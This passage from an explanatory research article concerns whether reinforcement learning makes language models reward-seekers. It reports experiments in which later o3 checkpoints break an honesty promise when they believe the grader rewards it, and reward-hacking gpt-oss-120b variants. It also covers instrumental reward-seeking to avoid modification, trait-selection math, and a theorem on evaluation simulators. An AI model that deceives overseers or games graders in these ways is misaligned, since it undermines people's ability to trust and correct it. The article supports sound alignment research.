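They then applied it to successive checkpoints of the o3 run. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the tendency to side with the grader rose during training. When the documents put two other authorities in conflict, such as users and leadership, the tendency to side with one over the other changed little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just more responsive to documents in general.

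In another experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its programming task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken if the grader rewards completion and leadership prefers honesty | Promise broken if the grader rewards honesty and leadership prefers completion | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | about 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | about 4.2 |

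The grader's supposed preference multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint had broken the promise at nearly the same rate before reading any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. The big change was that it mostly stopped breaking the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. This suggests that its honesty depended on what it expected the grader to reward.

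Højmark and colleagues also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b trained in *reward hacking*, which means cheating on tests to obtain a reward. These versions shifted in the grader's favour by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These effects may be larger or smaller in other settings. The researchers measured only programming tasks, and on some of them the models rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents. The researchers matched the documents for length, tone and variety, but cannot rule out some other difference that favoured one authority. The o3 checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would have.

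*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to a different model, Olmo 3, and did not find the increase in reward-seeking. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The two models differ in too many ways to tell why the results differ, but the Olmo result suggests that reinforcement learning need not make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

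### Following the grader, for whatever reason

A high Δ is evidence that the model's beliefs about the grader cause its choices, but it doesn't explain why the model cares about the grader's approval. Højmark and colleagues distinguish *terminal* reward-seeking, in which the model seeks approval as an end in itself, from *instrumental* reward-seeking, in which it seeks approval to protect some other aim, as it might if it wanted to avoid further modification. Both kinds of model would write comprehensions for a grader that likes them, so both would have a high Δ.

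The difference could matter a lot in use. An instrumental reward-seeker has no reason to satisfy a grader that can no longer affect anything it cares about. Telling the two apart would require another situation in which they would behave differently, such as one where the model believes the grader's verdict will have no consequences.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds further candidates. It describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that all do about as well in training as possible, and says there is no particular reason to favour it over the others. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses "motivation" only for a description of inputs and outputs that helps predict an AI's decisions, without assuming that any part inside the AI corresponds to a motive. Højmark and colleagues' results make most sense under this definition. The description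 "it does what it thinks the grader rewards" predicts the late checkpoint's behaviour on these tasks better than "it does what OpenAI's leadership wants".

A developer who finds reward-seeking might try to train it away by penalizing the model whenever it sides with the grader. But the penalty comes from another grader, and a reward-seeking model could avoid it by learning what that grader rewards in these particular tests. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized worse when a model was more aware of its graders.

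### Why more varied training may favour reward-seeking

Reward-seeking could spread through training even if nobody intends to reward it. The *Price equation*, from evolutionary biology, describes how selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form, with w for reproductive success and z for the trait, the change is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive if w and z tend to be high together, and a bar denotes an average. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to language models to follow traits that the reward function does not target.

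Suppose a model writes four answers. Two are correct and long, one is wrong and long, and one is wrong and short. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. Let w be the reward, and let z be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one. The average of z is 0.75, the average reward is 0.5, and the covariance of w and z is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125. The equation gives a change in the average of z of 0.125 / 0.5 = 0.25. If selection kept answers in proportion to their reward, all of them would therefore be long, even though the reward depends only on correctness.

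Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

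A toy calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose training has 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds in it. Each kind of task has its own narrow strategy, such as a standard way to fix a certain type of bug, with a starting weight of 1. The general strategy "work out what the grader wants and do that" succeeds on every kind of task but starts with a weight of 0.001.

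| Kinds of task | Rounds for each kind | Final weight of each narrow strategy | Final weight of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,049 |
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 1,049 |

With one kind of task, the narrow strategy keeps its thousandfold lead. With two kinds, the strategies end up about level, and with ten, the general strategy leads by 262 to 1. Total training is the same in each case, but each narrow strategy gains only from its own share of the rounds. *Physics of RL* reports a similar pattern in a different toy model, where enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very improbable. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor, so the boundary where reward-seeking begins to dominate is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

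However, "do what the developers want" is also a general strategy. If the graders reward what the developers want, it too succeeds in all 20 rounds, so variety works against narrow habits but leaves the ratio between this strategy and reward-seeking the same. Grader mistakes change the ratio. If the graders reward something unintended in ten rounds of a longer run, and a reward-seeking model anticipates this, reward-seeking gets ten extra doublings, a factor of 1,024, which is enough to make up a thousandfold disadvantage.

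So whether more variety helps depends on whether it ever makes the proxy lose reward.

| What varies in training | Proxy | Effect on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Length, with accuracy constant | Longer answers | Loses its advantage |
| The kind of task, with accurate graders | The grader's approval | Still earns full reward |
| The kind of task, with some mistaken graders | The grader's approval | Earns more than the intended goal |
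| The grader's standards, in ways the model cannot predict | The grader's approval | Loses reward until the model learns the standards |

The last row looks promising because a model that guesses wrongly about its grader can score lower than one that simply does the task well. But Højmark and colleagues expect further training to usually reduce such mistakes, and they expect models to find reward-seeking more easily as they become more aware of their own situation.

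The o3 results are consistent with Apollo Research's prediction but do not test it. The later checkpoints had more training than the earlier ones, whereas the prediction is about equal amounts of training that differ in variety. To test it directly, researchers could give several copies of one model the same amount of training on different numbers of task types and measure Δ in each.

### A weather reporter and the questions nobody can check

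Graders' accuracy matters most on questions that are too hard for them, the case Friedl and colleagues analyze. They start from *goal-environment ambiguity*, their name for training situations in which two goals always have the same optimal policies. This is stricter than having only non-distinguishing levels, because every policy that is optimal for the intended goal must also be optimal for the proxy.

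Their example is an AI that reads weather reports and answers questions about them. The reports give the temperature, rainfall and wind speed, so its developers can check answers about these directly. The developers also want to know whether the sun was shining, which the reports omit. Sunshine is a *latent* variable for them, meaning they can only infer it. The AI may be able to infer it better than they can from the same report.

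Friedl and colleagues call an answer *honest* if it gives the value the AI itself considers most probable. An *evaluation simulator* instead gives the value the evaluator considers most probable. Suppose the evaluator infers sunshine from temperature alone, and all the training reports come from a place where warm days are sunny and cool days are not. The evaluator is then always right, so an honest AI that can infer sunshine correctly gets the same reward as a simulator. If a later report comes from a warm, overcast day somewhere else, the honest AI answers "cloudy" and the simulator answers "sunny".

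Adding reports from the second place to the training set would distinguish the two, but in the simulator's favour, because the same evaluator would mark them. If 5% of the training reports describe warm, overcast days, the evaluator marks "sunny" as correct for all of them, so the honest reporter scores 95% and the simulator 100%. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, every *robustly capable* agent is an evaluation simulator. A robustly capable agent acts optimally for the training reward however the situation changes.

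Their impossibility theorem concerns the other case, in which the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. It applies to a training strategy if:

- the reward follows the evaluator's best guess,
- the evaluator is always right in the training situations but wrong in some situation outside them, and
- the strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, so that it may produce any of them.

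Such a strategy may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. Like their more general result about ambiguous goals, the theorem shows only that this failure is possible.

The third condition leaves the most room for exceptions. Friedl and colleagues describe their result as covering feedback that depends only on an agent's behaviour, but training on such feedback need not be indifferent between honesty and the simulator. A neural network's inductive biases might favour honesty, because reporting a belief is simpler than also modelling an evaluator, or they might favour the simulator. The theorem does not determine which. It also does not rule out strategies that look inside the agent and reward it for reporting what it internally represents as true, which Friedl and colleagues name as future work.

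Better evaluators are another solution. Astronomers could only infer Neptune's existence from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, a sunshine recorder at the weather station would let the developers observe sunshine directly instead of inferring it. They could then include warm, overcast days in training and mark the answers correctly, which would make these days proper distinguishing levels. Friedl and colleagues doubt that every fact of interest will ever be directly observable.

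Højmark and colleagues' test suggests a check that needs no sunshine recorder, although nobody seems to have tried it on this problem. A developer could train two copies of the reporter on different sets of documents about the evaluator's beliefs. In one set, the evaluator believes warm days are sunny, and in the other it believes they are cloudy. An honest reporter would give the same answer about a particular day in both cases, while a simulator would change its answer. A developer who discarded reporters that changed their answers would no longer be indifferent between equally capable agents, so the theorem would not apply. The check would still fail if the reporter disbelieved the documents or recognized the question as a test.
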